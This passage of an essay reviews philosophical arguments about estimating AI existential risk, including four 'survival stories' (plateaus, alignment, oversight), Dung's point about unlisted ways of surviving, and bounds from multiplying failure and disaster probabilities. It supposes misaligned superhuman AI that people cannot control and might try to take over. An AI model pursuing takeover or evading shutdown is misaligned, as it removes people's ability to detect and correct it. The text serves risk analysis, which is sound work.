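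People have lived with large companies for centuries and have learned to restrain them with laws, courts and competition, though not always well. That record is good evidence about companies run by people, but much weaker evidence about machines that could think faster than anyone restraining them. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but sees no way to become convinced that it is overwhelmingly likely.

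### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

Most arguments for AI risk describe how humanity might die. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end and ask how it might survive. Dung's commentary sets out their method. They name four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, because of scientific obstacles.
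- Cultural plateau: people choose not to build AI that powerful.
- Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy us.
- Oversight: some AI would destroy us, but people can reliably detect it and switch it off.

If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is lost only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, one multiplies the chance that the first fails, the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Suppose the chances are 80%, 90%, 50% and 50%. Then

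0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18,

so the risk is 18%. Someone can think each of the last two safeguards as likely as not to work and still end up with a figure that would alarm most governments.

Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist, most have goals we would dislike, and people can't control them. Humanity might still survive if the other systems would stop any one that tried to take over, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity so far. If this has a 40% chance of saving us once the other four stories have failed, the risk falls from 18% to about 11%.

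More generally, let R be the estimate from the listed stories and s the chance that some unlisted one saves us when all of those fail. The risk is then

R × (1 − s).

Unproduced alternatives can therefore lower an estimate of risk, even though unlisted dangers raise the total. This is the best use a critic can make of them, but the critic still needs a reason to think that s is large. To bring an 18% estimate below 1%, s would have to be more than 94%, which means that something nobody has thought of would almost always prevent the catastrophe.

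Dung thinks that adding a fifth story, "humanity survives in some other way", doesn't solve the problem, because we can't estimate the probability of a story when we have no idea what it contains. Defining oversight broadly enough to cover rival AI systems doesn't help either if nobody thought about them when choosing the 50%, because including a possibility improves an estimate only when people consider it.

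Dung may be too pessimistic about the fifth story. Grace mentions the "population bomb", a persuasive argument that disaster was coming, which turned out to be wrong. Researchers could collect such alarms and count how often people escaped for reasons that nobody had listed in advance. This would give only a rough starting point for s, because the collection can't include an alarm that ended in extinction, and because no earlier danger could work against the people trying to prevent it.

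Adding up ways for humanity to die has the opposite weakness. Suppose we give misaligned AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity and misuse of AI a 3% chance if misalignment doesn't. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785,

or about 8%, and any route to disaster that we have missed would make it higher. Dung therefore recommends using both methods. The ways to die give a lower bound and the ways to survive give an upper one, so the risk in this example is between 8% and 18%. If the lower bound ever came out above the upper one, we would know that at least one of the estimates was wrong.

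These bounds are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. People tend to overrate a possibility that someone has described in detail, so a vivid account of a takeover could push the "lower" bound above the true risk. The upper bound could be too high if someone underrates alignment research, or too low if they overrate it.

The risk estimate also depends on how finely we divide the survival stories. Suppose we give every story, however narrow, a 20% chance of working after the others have failed. With four stories the risk is 41%, with ten it is 11%, and with 20 it is about 1%. A critic could reach a comforting figure by splitting "oversight" into government inspectors, company inspectors and a dozen other kinds, just as an advocate could fill a list of dangers with viruses. A new story should count as a separate factor only if it could still work when the others have failed, and the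 chance we give it has to take those failures into account. For example, inspectors who all rely on the same faulty test will probably fail together.
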